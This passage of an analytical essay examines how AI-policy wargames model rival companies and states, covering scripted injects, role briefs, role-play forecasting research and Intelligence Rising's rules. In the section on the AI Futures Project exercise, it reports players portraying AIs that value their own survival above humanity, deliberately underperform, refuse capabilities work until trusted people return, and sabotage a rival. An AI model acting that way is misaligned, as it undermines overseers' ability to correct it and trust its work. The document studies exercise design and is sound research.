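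Such a set can be used to test a policy like the three-month pause. In the second ending of Plateau, FrontierAI leads OmniAI by four months, so a pause would cut its lead to one month if OmniAI kept working. In the first ending, there is much less to race for, so FrontierAI would lose little by pausing. If the policy only works when the training run fails, its supporters should know that before they recommend it.

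Which of the two endings of Plateau happens depends on whether a training run works, not on any government decision. Competitors respond to the result of that run. A policymaker can learn from the endings what kind of rival to prepare for, but not how to get a better one.

Scripts also go out of date. The Centre stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025. In the Plateau scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026, but real models were improving fast at that time. One wrong guess matters less in a set of scenarios than in a single story.

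### What a fixed script leaves out

Scripts take little effort to prepare and keep the rival's behaviour the same in every session. They suit RAND's aim, which was to learn which questions officials would ask in a crisis and which capabilities they would find they lacked. Even if no one plays China, players can discover that they have no way to check a company's claim about AGI.

Scripting a rival's actions becomes a problem when an exercise is used to find the best policy. Smith and colleagues plan to analyse larger numbers of runs to judge which policies the US government should pursue. Much of judging a policy aimed at a rival is judging how it affects the rival, but a scripted rival does not respond to the policy. Players may agree that a crash programme would frighten China into negotiating, or that it would provoke an attack, but the second turn will not test either prediction.

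*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players discussed where the thresholds for deterrence might lie. But a threat can deter rivals only if they can decide to stop, and the script had already determined that these rivals would race.

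Players can also learn the wrong lesson from a script in which the crisis always gets worse. If a group recommends restraint and the next briefing reports a bigger crisis, the players may conclude that restraint failed, even though they would have received the same briefing if they had recommended force. The facilitator should tell every group that its advice did not affect the briefing.

People outside the exercise can also mistake the script for a finding. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises AI companies for rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack, and argues that news media treat such scenarios as evidence that the threat is real. They could treat a $200 billion Chinese programme the same way. RAND's designers invented the programme to start a discussion, and it is no more likely because officials spent two hours taking it seriously.

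### Scripts that respond to the players

Designers can fix part of this without having a live player act as the rival. One method is a branching script, in which the organisers write several versions of the second turn and choose one based on the players' advice in the first. Two Moonshots might have the following branches, with a die roll deciding between two Chinese responses to each kind of advice.

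| Players' advice in turn one | China's response on a roll of 1–3 | China's response on a roll of 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up US developers | Doubles its budget | Keeps to its plan because it can't get more chips |
| Act against the Chinese programme | Retaliates against US data centres | Slows down and asks for talks |
| Seek an agreement | Agrees and admits inspectors | Agrees but continues in secret |

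These responses are still the designer's guesses, but they let players see their advice have consequences, and players can't count on getting the one they hoped for. In the last case, the organisers should at first tell the players only that China has agreed, then reveal the secret work in a third turn or in the debrief.

Someone has to decide which row applies before the second briefing. Committees tend to recommend a bit of everything, so the facilitator could have the players vote for one main course of action.

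Branching reduces the consistency that makes scripts attractive. RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. If those runs were spread evenly over the table's six outcomes, each outcome would get one run, and nobody could tell whether a result came from the script or from the group. Six runs of each outcome would take 36 sessions, which is realistic for an organisation that has run hundreds, but not for most others.

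The number of versions also grows quickly with the number of turns. With six outcomes per turn, there are 36 possible histories after two turns and 216 after three. Designers can track a few facts, such as how far behind the rival is and whether it is hostile, and write one briefing for each combination of those facts instead of one for each history.

Written triggers are more flexible than branches. A trigger is a rule that the organisers set before play for how the rival responds to a particular action by the players. For instance, if the United States publicly gives its developers more than $50 billion, China doubles its own budget. Several triggers can apply in the same turn, so the organisers don't have to fit the players' advice into a single category.

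A good trigger depends on what the rival could know. China can't react to a secret American programme unless it finds out, so the rule needs to include a probability that China discovers the programme. The trigger should also depend on the rival's position. In the pause example, a rival six months behind had more reason to steal the leader's model than a rival one month behind. A trigger can reflect this by having China attempt a theft if its programme is more than four months behind and the United States has refused talks. Designers should also include triggers that reduce tension, or every path will lead to escalation.

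*Snow Globe* (2025) describes an AI system that can write injects during the game in response to players' decisions. The system can handle moves that no designer expected, but two groups that make the same decision may get different news. Triggers written in advance are more predictable, and the organisers can show them to the players in the debrief. A former official who thinks China would never double its budget over a mere announcement can then say so, and the organisers can change the rule before the next run.

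## Rivals played by people

A person playing a rival can respond to moves the organisers didn't anticipate, whereas a scripted rival can respond only to those covered by its written triggers. However, two people given the same role brief may play it very differently.

### What goes into a role brief

A role brief can set out a rival's red lines, the things it would never do or accept, as well as its goals, resources and knowledge. *OpenBrain* is a brief for a game that Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, designed for its retreat. The player runs the world's leading AI company, which takes its name from *AI 2027*. The company has the best model, a much stronger one four months away, and $40 billion a year to spend on compute. But its revenue doesn't cover that spending, its managers are ignoring the safety team's warnings, and Chinese spies probably work there. If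 its key researchers leave, the next model will take 12 months instead of four.

The brief also covers OpenBrain's relationships with Prometheus and China. Prometheus, a smaller competitor, is hiring away OpenBrain's staff by presenting itself as the responsible alternative. China wants to steal OpenBrain's models, but also gives the company its best argument against regulation.

In this game, each team has four private scores out of 100, and the team with the highest total wins. OpenBrain starts with 80 for its lead in capability, 60 for revenue, 55 for freedom from regulation and 65 for keeping its talent. A capability score below 50 means OpenBrain has lost its place at the frontier, and a score below 30 for freedom from regulation means the government has in effect nationalised it.

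None of the four scores measures safety. In the overview for all teams, Contrary Research tells OpenBrain not to build something it can't control, but the win condition in the company's own brief omits this instruction. A player who wants to win will treat the safety team's warnings mainly as a threat to morale and a source of bad headlines. Some real companies may think this way too, but if OpenBrain neglects safety in the game, the scoring is a likely reason.

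Scoring can also affect whether a company pauses. Suppose the combined score is a simple average of four scores, and a three-month pause lowers OpenBrain's capability score by 12 points but raises its scores with regulators and staff by 8 each. The average rises by (−12 + 8 + 8)/4 = 1 point, so the player should pause. If investors also react badly and the revenue score falls by 8 points, the average drops by 1 point, and the player should carry on.

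### "Win the race" and fuller briefs

Many briefs are much simpler than this. Aerospace, a US non-profit research corporation, describes a game by the investment firm Lux Capital in which eight leaders played AI chief executives and government bodies. Over four rounds they competed "to outpace China in AI tech milestones". Players given that goal will race unless something stops them, so it would be a mistake to treat their racing as a finding.

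The two kinds of brief are likely to produce different behaviour in the same situations.

| Situation | With "win the race" | With investors, staff, regulators and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor proposes a three-month pause | Refuses, or agrees and keeps training in secret | Asks who will pay for $10 billion of idle compute, and what regulators will offer in return |
| The safety team finds a serious problem | Carries on unless the problem slows the company down | Weighs the delay against losing researchers to Prometheus |
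| The government offers money in exchange for oversight | Accepts if the money buys speed | May refuse for fear of nationalisation |
| A competitor takes the lead | Spends less on safety | May spend less on safety, but may also sell an older model more cheaply or lobby for stricter rules |

The fuller brief gives other teams more ways to influence the company. A government can offer contracts, and Prometheus can attract the company's researchers. If the player only wants to be first, the only useful offers are those that affect speed.

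A fuller brief is not always better, though. A player with a dozen conflicting pressures can justify almost any decision, so the rival may behave very differently from one session to the next. Players also forget long briefs. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, a guide to using role-play for forecasting, recommends descriptions of about a page. A short instruction such as "win the race" is reasonable if the organisers want to know whether a policy would survive a ruthless competitor, but they shouldn't present that competitor as a prediction.

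Doubts are the easiest part of a brief to leave out. A chief executive may be unsure whether the next model will work, whether the safety team is right, or whether the board would support a delay. Designers can include these doubts by having two people play the chief executive and the head of safety, and giving them different information. Armstrong advises using as many players per side as there are real decision-makers, or at least more than one. *The Endgame*, a live game discussed in *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, has about 40 players, which leaves room for disagreement inside a company.

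### Private talks and secret aims

A live rival adds to an exercise mostly through its dealings with the other teams. In each round of the Contrary game, players hold an open discussion and private conversations, and then all teams submit secret written actions at once. Players see only their own scores, so they can lie about how well they are doing.

The timetable limits this diplomacy. Private talks last two minutes per round. Five teams make ten possible pairs, and if the teams stay together, only two pairs can talk at once. It would therefore take five rounds for every team to meet every other, so an agreement may fail only because the players ran out of time.

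Putting all the teams in one room makes diplomacy too easy. The player acting as a US chief executive can walk over to the Chinese leadership team and make a deal without interpreters or competition lawyers, and without anyone in Washington noticing. If the exercise is testing whether rivals could agree on a pause, the facilitator could require some messages to go through an intermediary, or let another team intercept them.

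Contrary Research also gives each team a secret personal objective, which it reveals at the end. A chief executive might want to protect their reputation or secure a government job. This helps players understand that a rival can look irrational because they have misjudged its aims. In research, secret objectives add noise unless the organisers give each role the same objective every time or deliberately vary the objectives and compare the results.

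### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise gives players roles in the world of *AI 2027*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes a session with a dozen people. The US president and the president's chief of staff had separate players, while one person represented everyone working on AI safety. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran the game. Each 30-minute round covered a few months of game time, and AI became more capable at the pace of the original scenario.

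Adler played the AI and first rolled dice to determine its values. The AI wasn't malicious, but if it had to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Participants in other sessions say the AI's goals can also be good, or a mixture of good and bad.

The other players don't know the result of the roll and can badly misread what the AI does. Participants describe a game in which a Western AI with good values kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming. The Western teams were horrified because they thought the AI was hostile. Its player explained afterwards that they had wanted a smooth transition to a world with AGI. In another session, the American AI refused to do more capabilities work until people it trusted were back in charge of its company, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

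The companies and governments have no similar roll. Their players usually behave as they expect the real ones to, although the organisers have also run a version with an unusually capable and worried Chinese government. The dice therefore represent uncertainty about the AI but not about China, whose behaviour depends on who is playing it. A designer could add a roll for the rival government. On a 1 or 2, its leaders would fear losing control of AI, on a 3 or 4 they would care mainly about falling behind, and on a 5 or 6 they wouldn't believe AGI is close. The player would have to act on the result even if it seemed unlikely.

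The pace of the game also affects how rivals behave. If twelve people share a 30-minute round equally, each has two and a half minutes to cover several months of decisions. That is too little time to play out a disagreement between a Chinese ministry and a Chinese company, so China behaves as a unified actor.

Adler also pointed out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than any human player. The human teams may therefore seem better at containing the AI than they would be in reality. Companies and governments are easier to play because people can at least understand their options.

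### Does playing a rival predict what it will do?

When New Zealand's government split up its state electricity generator in 1999, Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. Their decisions in those roles differed so much from what they believed would happen that they ignored the result. A manager later said that the role-play had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had been costly.

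Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then tests role-play systematically. Green compared three ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Forecasters chose each prediction from a list of possible decisions.

- Unaided judges, mostly students, read about the conflict and both sides' roles, and picked the decision they thought most likely.
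- Game theorists received the same material by email.
- Role-players, also mostly students, each read one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. They then met in groups, wearing name badges, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

On average, the role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

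Green's 2005 follow-up, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts. It dropped one about a drug company because only one side had taken part in the role-play. The combined results for the remaining eight are below.

| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
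| American football players and team owners | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Syria and Iraq over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and hospital management | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
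| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times (0.5⁸). Before seeing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically expected 50% accuracy from game theorists and 40% from role-players.

Combining sessions improved accuracy further. The role-players' most common decision matched the actual outcome in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast did so in only three. In the artists' dispute, most role-playing groups chose a different outcome, though often one close to what happened. More sessions would not have fixed this. If players share a mistaken idea about a rival, repeating the game only makes the organisers more confident in it.

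A simpler method is to ask someone to imagine being the rival. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this with nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each side would see the situation. The experts' forecasts were right 31% of the time and the novices' 33%, compared with 28% for random choice. Groups of novices who took on the roles and interacted with each other were right 60% of the time.

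This is a problem for written scenarios and scripted exercises. An author who works out how China would respond to a US pause is doing much the same as those naval students, though probably with more time and knowledge. Knowledge alone may not help much. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2021), experts on conflict did no better than chance with unaided judgement, but they improved when they compared the case with similar past conflicts in a structured way.

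Armstrong argues that role-play succeeds because conflicts develop through a series of reactions. To predict how a negotiation will end, an expert has to guess one side's offer, the other side's answer, the reply to that, and so on, and the uncertainty grows at each step. Role-players produce the sequence by acting it out.

Having a role also changes how people read the facts. Armstrong cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which 47 pairs of people read their roles before reading a legal case and 47 pairs read them afterwards. The two groups negotiated different outcomes. Organisers of AI exercises should therefore hand out role briefs before they describe the scenario.

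### Objections to the studies

Critics thought Green's choice of conflicts might have been unfair to the game theorists. Green responded by choosing three new cases to match the kinds of conflict that game theorists had written about, such as civil unrest and competition for a shared resource. The game theorists improved to 39% on those, but the role-players got 63%.

A more serious objection is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first contacted sent back forecasts, and they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Green found no evidence that they had built formal models, and concedes that the studies tested what game theorists know rather than game theory itself. Extra effort might not have helped, since neither experience nor time spent was associated with greater accuracy. Even so, these results do not prove that people predict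 rivals better than equations do.

Hindsight is another limitation, because for most of the conflicts the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after they knew the outcome. Before a real crisis, nobody can be sure that such a list includes the decision a rival will make.

The two researchers also weren't independent of each other. The data for four of Green's first six conflicts came largely from Armstrong's earlier studies. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a favourable review of Green's results, Armstrong (2002) discloses that he told Green the journal would accept the paper if it dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. They later worked together on role thinking. Armstrong wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work, as did Green (2002) in *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to critics. Until that happens, the large gap between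 role-play and the other methods deserves some caution.

### Why AI is a harder case

Green's role-players faced one decision with a short list of options. A game about AI involves a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. If players had a 62% chance of predicting the rival's move correctly each turn, independently of other turns, they would get all four turns of a short game right about 15% of the time (0.62⁴) and all eight turns of a long one about 2% of the time. They are therefore much more likely to predict the rival's first reaction than how the race ends.

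Most AI games also have many more sides. Armstrong expects role-play to do best when two parties interact, and describes a case with many more. Students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom a US party will nominate for president, with players representing states, interest groups and politicians. In the 12 contests up to 1984 for which polls existed, the convention was right eight times, the same as the polls.

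People who play a nurse or a hospital manager can draw on ordinary experience of pay disputes. Few players know what it is like to run a frontier developer, and nobody has experience of AGI. Armstrong thinks role-play is especially useful for big changes, because experts have no experience of them either. That is a reason to prefer role-play to an expert's guess, but it doesn't mean role-play will be right 62% of the time.

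Nobody can yet check most predictions from AI games, because the events in them haven't happened. Organisers could start with smaller questions, such as whether a particular company will delay a release after a rival's launch. They could have groups play out the situation, record the decisions, and compare them with what the company does three months later. A few dozen such tests would give better evidence about AI role-play than role-plays of disputes involving nurses and football players.

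### How the choice of players distorts the rival

Players can easily fall into mirror-imaging in a live game. Suppose a safety researcher playing the Chinese leadership hears that an American model has tried to escape. The researcher finds the evidence alarming, so they play the leadership as alarmed too and ask for talks. A real official in Beijing might suspect an American trick to slow China down.

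Part of the problem is how organisers instruct the player. They can ask people to do what they would do in the rival's position, or what they think the real decision-maker would do. Armstrong reports that the choice can change outcomes substantially and that nobody knows which is more accurate. He advises running some sessions each way and trusting the results less if they differ. In an AI game, comparing the sessions would show how much of China's behaviour comes from its position in the race and how much from the players' ideas about China.

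Organisers could also disguise the country to test whether players are responding to the rival's situation or to their opinions of China. The students who were 90% right about Syria and Iraq worked from a description with invented names, so they didn't need opinions about either government. Organisers could similarly replace China with an unnamed state that is six months behind and short of chips. If players make the same moves in both versions, their behaviour probably comes from the situation.

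Western players usually find Western roles easier. They know that a US president has to deal with Congress, the courts and donors, and can fill gaps in the brief from memory. Many players, and often the designers too, have only a general picture of China's government as one that plans ahead and gets its way. In Contrary Research's overview, the US team faces "democratic constraints, corporate lobbying, and election cycles", while the Chinese team can "move fast" and doesn't answer to voters. None of the five teams represents a Chinese company, so no one can refuse Beijing's orders or compete with another Chinese developer for chips.

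Even Western roles become difficult when the government changes. The games that Avin and colleagues described cover at least four years, which is long enough to include a US presidential election. Someone who has spent two hours playing a president from one party may then have to play one from the other. Players find that switch hard and tend to keep defending their earlier policies. The simplest solution is to have another person take over after the election, with a separate brief. That person should be free to decide whether to keep any agreement the previous president signed.

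Players from AI safety circles cause a subtler distortion. They are the most likely to volunteer for these games, and many already expect AI to advance quickly and companies to cut corners. They may play a chief executive as more reckless than the real one, or as someone who privately agrees with them and only needs a good argument. If every session includes such players, the results of different games are far from independent evidence.

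Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran an adaptation of the AI Futures exercise with 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. It assigned roles, including governments, AI developers and meat companies, according to what the participants knew, and they played four rounds in three hours. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, and the game ended with the United States and China close to war. The organisation's other runs also ended in escalation between the two countries. This could be because their rivalry really is that hard to escape, or because the scenarios and the players' expectations were similar each time. Sentient Futures warns that the game was only as good as the participants' ability to model their characters' perspectives.

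### Finding better players

It's worth having a specialist on China play the Chinese government, but the evidence for doing so is weaker than one might expect. According to Armstrong, the little research on casting suggests that it isn't critical, and a 1977 review of political role-playing found similar results with experts and novices. When Green gave the leading parts in the steel company to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers, five of eight groups made the right prediction, compared with five of nine groups without such casting.

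But those players got most of what they needed from a short description. In an AI game, the player has to know things a short description rarely covers, such as which officials can overrule a ministry. So expertise probably matters more in AI games than it did in Green's conflicts, particularly for roles the other participants know little about.

Former employees can play a company the way regional experts play a country. They know who has to approve a release and whether anyone listens to the safety team. But their knowledge becomes outdated quickly in this industry, and some left because they disagreed with the company, which may affect how they play it. Confidentiality agreements can also stop them from explaining their choices in the debrief. Two people who left the same company at different times, and for different reasons, would make a better team than either alone.

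A third option is a separate team that spends weeks studying the rival's past conduct before playing it. Such a team is less likely to make up the rival's behaviour on the spot, but it may be tempted to play to win, with clever tactics that the real company would never try. In the debrief, the organisers should judge the team by whether people who know the rival find its moves believable, not by whether it won.

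Students can fill some of the seats. By Green's estimate, a student's time costs at most a sixth as much as an expert's. The budget for three sessions of 12 experts would therefore pay for at least eight sessions of three experts and nine students. The experts could write the briefs for China and the leading companies, play the hardest roles, and object when another player does something the real rival could not do.

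Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another, and using the share that end in a given decision as the probability of that decision. If the rival keeps working during the leader's pause in eight of ten sessions, the estimate is 80%. But with so few sessions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, even if the players perfectly match the people they represent.

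## Rules for what happens when rivals' moves meet

When the person playing China tries to steal an American company's research, someone has to decide whether the theft succeeds and whether the company finds out. These rulings can change the race as much as the players' decisions do. They also influence those decisions, because players try whatever they think will work.

### How Intelligence Rising works

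Intelligence Rising is the most fully described AI game of this kind. Its two states and two companies might be the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game's introductory slides, a round takes about half an hour and a game has four to six rounds. With briefing and discussion, the event lasts four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

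All teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything together. So a team can't wait to see whether its rival keeps a promise before deciding whether to keep its own. Every turn, each team chooses:

- **Two policy actions.** These are free-form. A team might recruit researchers, propose a treaty or hack a competitor. One action can be secret, but at least one must be public.
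- **An allocation of research effort.** The team assigns all its "talent", meaning its AI researchers, to projects. It can do this publicly or in secret.

Teams also have a budget and three kinds of power. They use soft power to persuade people, attract researchers and pass laws; hard power to take military action; and cyber power to hack others or defend themselves.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt the next. The current tree has two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and last level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means a system that acts to achieve goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more specialised systems.

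Avin and colleagues gave teams one die for each unit of talent on a project, and in the introductory slides a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die is a success. If one success is enough, a project with three units of talent succeeds 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). Some advances bring rewards, so an early lead tends to grow. For example, the sample card "General Language Model" gives a team an extra unit of talent, and a fourth die would raise the chance of success on its next project to 80%.

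The game tracks global stability on a ten-point scale, starting at 7. Stability falls when teams attack each other or when nobody deals with "concerns", the harmful effects of new AI products. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if a team builds AGI or comprehensive AI services without enough safety work. A team wins by building either one safely, or by keeping its budget or one of its powers three points above the next highest team's for a full turn.

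Some policy actions need extra rolls. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require a roll for opposition in Congress, or have the company use its soft power to fight the move in court. The facilitators treat full nationalisation as acceptable in China, so a Chinese team can usually take over a company more easily.

If the teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator can run a defection check by asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat. This rule may encourage defection, because asking could suggest cheating to players who would otherwise have kept the treaty. If cheating doesn't use up one of a team's two actions, it also takes less effort in the game than a secret programme would in reality.

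A team that completes AGI has to roll for its safety, with better odds if the necessary safety research exists. If several teams finish on the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system independently has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 64% with two systems and 51% with three.

### One turn, step by step

The numbers and the rule for theft in this example are invented. An American company has 5 units of talent and 2 points of cyber power, and the Chinese government has 4 points of cyber power.

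1. **Negotiation.** China proposes talks on AI safety, and the company says it is interested.
2. **Commitment.** The company puts two units of talent on a public product and three on a secret attempt at the next technology. Its public action is a promise to attend the talks. Its secret action is to improve its security, which raises its cyber power to 3. China's public action is to invite other companies to the talks, and its secret action is to try to steal the American company's research.
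3. **Research.** The facilitator privately rolls three dice for the secret project and gets 2, 3 and 5. The 5 is a success, so the company has its breakthrough.
4. **Theft.** China gets one die for each point by which its cyber power exceeds the company's, which means one die this turn. It needs a 5 or 6 and rolls a 6, so it now has the breakthrough too.
5. **News.** The facilitator tells each team its own result in private. In public, everyone hears only about the safety talks.

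The company starts the next turn believing it is ahead, so it may spend that turn on safety or reject a deal it would have accepted if it had known about the theft.

The facilitator's decisions, as well as the dice, shaped this outcome. The facilitator resolved the research before the theft. If the theft had come first, there would have been nothing to steal. The facilitator also assumed that China left no traces. If the company had discovered the theft and gone public, the facilitator might have lowered global stability from 7 to 6, and the talks would probably have collapsed.

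### Changing one rule

To compare the teams' options, suppose the company gains 10 points and China loses 10 if only the company has a breakthrough. If both have it, neither gains or loses points. Each team could instead use its secret action to hire researchers, for a guaranteed gain of 1 point. The company could also move its three secret researchers to a second product worth 2 points.

Under the rules above, the company makes a breakthrough and keeps it to itself 47% of the time (0.70 × 2/3), for an average of 4.7 points. If it hired researchers instead of improving its security, China would roll two dice for the theft and succeed 56% of the time. The company would then average 4.1 points, including the point for hiring, so it should improve its security. China should attempt the theft, because it loses an average of 4.7 points if it does and 6.0 if it hires.

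Two other versions of the rules lead to different choices. In one, theft is harder because China needs two successes. In the other, teams have to publish all their research.

| Rules | Company's best move | China's best move | Average score, company | Average score, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy allowed, one success needed for theft | Research in secret and improve security | Steal | 4.7 | −4.7 |
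| Secrecy allowed, two successes needed for theft | Research in secret and hire | Hire | 8.0 | −6.0 |
| All research published | Make a second product and hire | Hire | 3.0 | 1.0 |

When theft is harder, China would succeed only one time in nine against a company that hadn't improved its security, which is too rarely to justify giving up a guaranteed point. The company can also hire, since better security would save it less than a point even if China attacked. When teams have to publish everything, the company gains nothing from breakthroughs because China gets them at the same time, so it turns to products, and China has nothing to steal.

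China's player has the same goals in all three versions, but an observer might conclude from the first alone that China is inclined to steal, or from the second alone that it prefers to compete by hiring.

The table also assumes that China expects the company to have a secret project, but in the game China has to commit to a move without knowing whether there is one. Against a company with improved security, a theft attempt gains an average of 2.3 points if there is a project and nothing if there isn't. Theft is therefore better than hiring only if China thinks a secret project is at least 43% likely. If China's player can see that only two of the company's five researchers are working on the public product, they can easily guess what the other three are doing. The facilitator has to decide whether China's player can see this.

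### Judgement, argument and fixed rules

Intelligence Rising has fixed rules for research but relies heavily on the facilitator's judgement for policy actions. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that how much the referees decide is separate from how much depends on chance. A facilitator who rules by judgement can still roll dice, and a fixed rule may involve no chance.

Umpires were already using free judgement in nineteenth-century wargames. According to Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame*, umpires in the freer version, common after 1870, had no rules for resolving battles. They listened to both sides' plans and decided using historical precedent, debate and their own experience. In the example, a facilitator who believes that a major intelligence service can get into any company would let the theft succeed. Deciding this way takes seconds and works just as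 well if China bribes an employee instead of hacking. But a facilitator who thinks the company's security is good might decide the opposite.

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual adjudication methods become unreliable when a game deals with a new kind of problem, for which there is little experience or data. One reason is that designers treat adjudicators as impartial when they are dominant players. The argument applies strongly to games about AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising varied in how they handled nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI.

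Downes-Martin also blames designers for making the players' decisions the main output of a game. Organisers of AI games should also record the facilitator's rulings and the reasons for them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a company lost its lead because of bad strategy or because the facilitator thinks companies have poor security.

In a matrix game, players argue about what should happen. China's team might say that it already has an agent inside the company, and the company's team might reply that it keeps secret research on isolated computers. The umpire then gives each outcome a probability, such as 60% for a successful theft, and rolls dice. This lets players who know about security correct an umpire who doesn't, though it also favours people who argue well. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term differently, for games in which tables of resources help to settle the results.)

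Matrix games suit public moves better than secret ones. China can't argue in front of the company that its theft would succeed without revealing the theft, so the umpire would have to hear China's case in private, with no reply from the company. Arguing over moves is also slow. Four teams with two policy actions each make eight moves per turn, and discussing each one for five minutes would take 40 minutes, longer than a whole round of Intelligence Rising.

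With fixed rules, the same roll gives the same result whoever runs the game. Players can work out the odds before they choose, and critics can check them afterwards. Setting the odds is difficult, however. Mouat's (2025) presentation on adjudication lists sources such as weapons trials, historical analysis and personal judgement. An army can test how often a missile hits its target, but nobody can run trials of stealing an AGI. A fixed rule for such a theft therefore also depends on judgement, but the designer makes that judgement once, before play, and applies it to everyone.

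Mouat's list of methods also includes "senior officer present", and AI games can work the same way if everyone defers to the best-known researcher in the room. War Room (2026) describes instructors at the US Army War College using a language model to support their rulings.

### When nothing limits a rival's move

The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's game for about 40 players, has three rounds and almost no fixed rules. The players represent companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the US and Chinese governments, investors, the public and AI. Teams have no stock of money, chips or researchers to spend. As *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* explains, OpenAI's players can simply declare that they are releasing a new model, and China's can declare a cyberattack. Only their imagination, their idea of the role and the facilitator limit what they can do.

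In the example, China had one secret action and had to choose between stealing and hiring. Without a limit on actions, it could do both and attack three other companies as well, so its moves would reveal little about its priorities. An observer also couldn't tell whether an aggressive rival was desperate or just had nothing to lose by attacking.

Players in a Berkeley test of the game didn't know whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as its action, or whether it could also do something else in the same round. The United States and China went to war early. The three people playing the public complained for two rounds and then attempted a coup against the US government, which the game never resolved.

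The number of rulings is part of the problem. One participant, who had also played the AI Futures Project's exercise, said The Endgame took an hour and a half and the other game took more than six hours. Forty players in teams of three make about 13 teams. If each team makes one move per round and the facilitator spends half the time on rulings, each move gets about 70 seconds. The participant thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame, but was frustrated with both games. They wanted to trust that creative strategies would have accurate consequences, but felt limited by the time the facilitator had for quick, improvised decisions.

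*Thoughts on ai safety megagame design* recommends limiting teams with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. A lab would need talent and a lot of compute to train a new model, and would have to reserve some compute to run its existing ones. In December 2024, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a large three-hour game called Age of Intelligence, in which 30 players formed five teams with unequal resources. An environmental activist and an investigative journalist played outside the teams. The journalist is useful because a player's work, as well as a dice roll, can then reveal secret projects.

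### Claims about the world in the rules

Rules that look like bookkeeping can contain strong claims about real rivals, such as how much capability research they must give up to work on safety. In Intelligence Rising, researchers working on safety can't work on making AI more capable in the same turn. Suppose the company in the example could put its three secret researchers on safety, raising its chance of passing the final safety roll from four in six to five in six. If a safe finish is worth 60 points, this work is worth 10 points and is the company's best choice. If a safe finish is worth 20, the work is worth only 3.3 points, and the company should do secret research instead. A designer can therefore make the same company look responsible or reckless by changing the value of a safe finish. Real safety research may also make a model more useful, in which case a rule that treats it only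 as lost capability research exaggerates the temptation to skip it.

The theft rules build in an assumption about how well companies can protect themselves. In Intelligence Rising, companies and states can pool their cyber power for defence, but an attack may still succeed on a lucky roll even if the defenders are as strong as the attacker. Players who see this happen may conclude that securing a model is hardly worthwhile, even though the designers chose the odds.

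It is just as important to decide which moves rivals can see. In Intelligence Rising, everyone sees a state build up hard power, but a team can often build up cyber power in secret. Players also need to understand how secrecy works. In one online game, the person playing Alphabet wanted to pursue AGI secretly, in breach of a treaty, but didn't know how, so they assigned the researchers openly. China responded with military and cyber attacks. The facilitator later said that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the work secret and that dice should have decided whether it did, but that the move had come as a surprise.

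A designer could instead give every secret project a chance of being exposed each turn. If that chance is one in three, a three-turn project stays hidden about 30% of the time. The chance should probably be higher for a project that needs a huge new data centre than for one that needs a few researchers.

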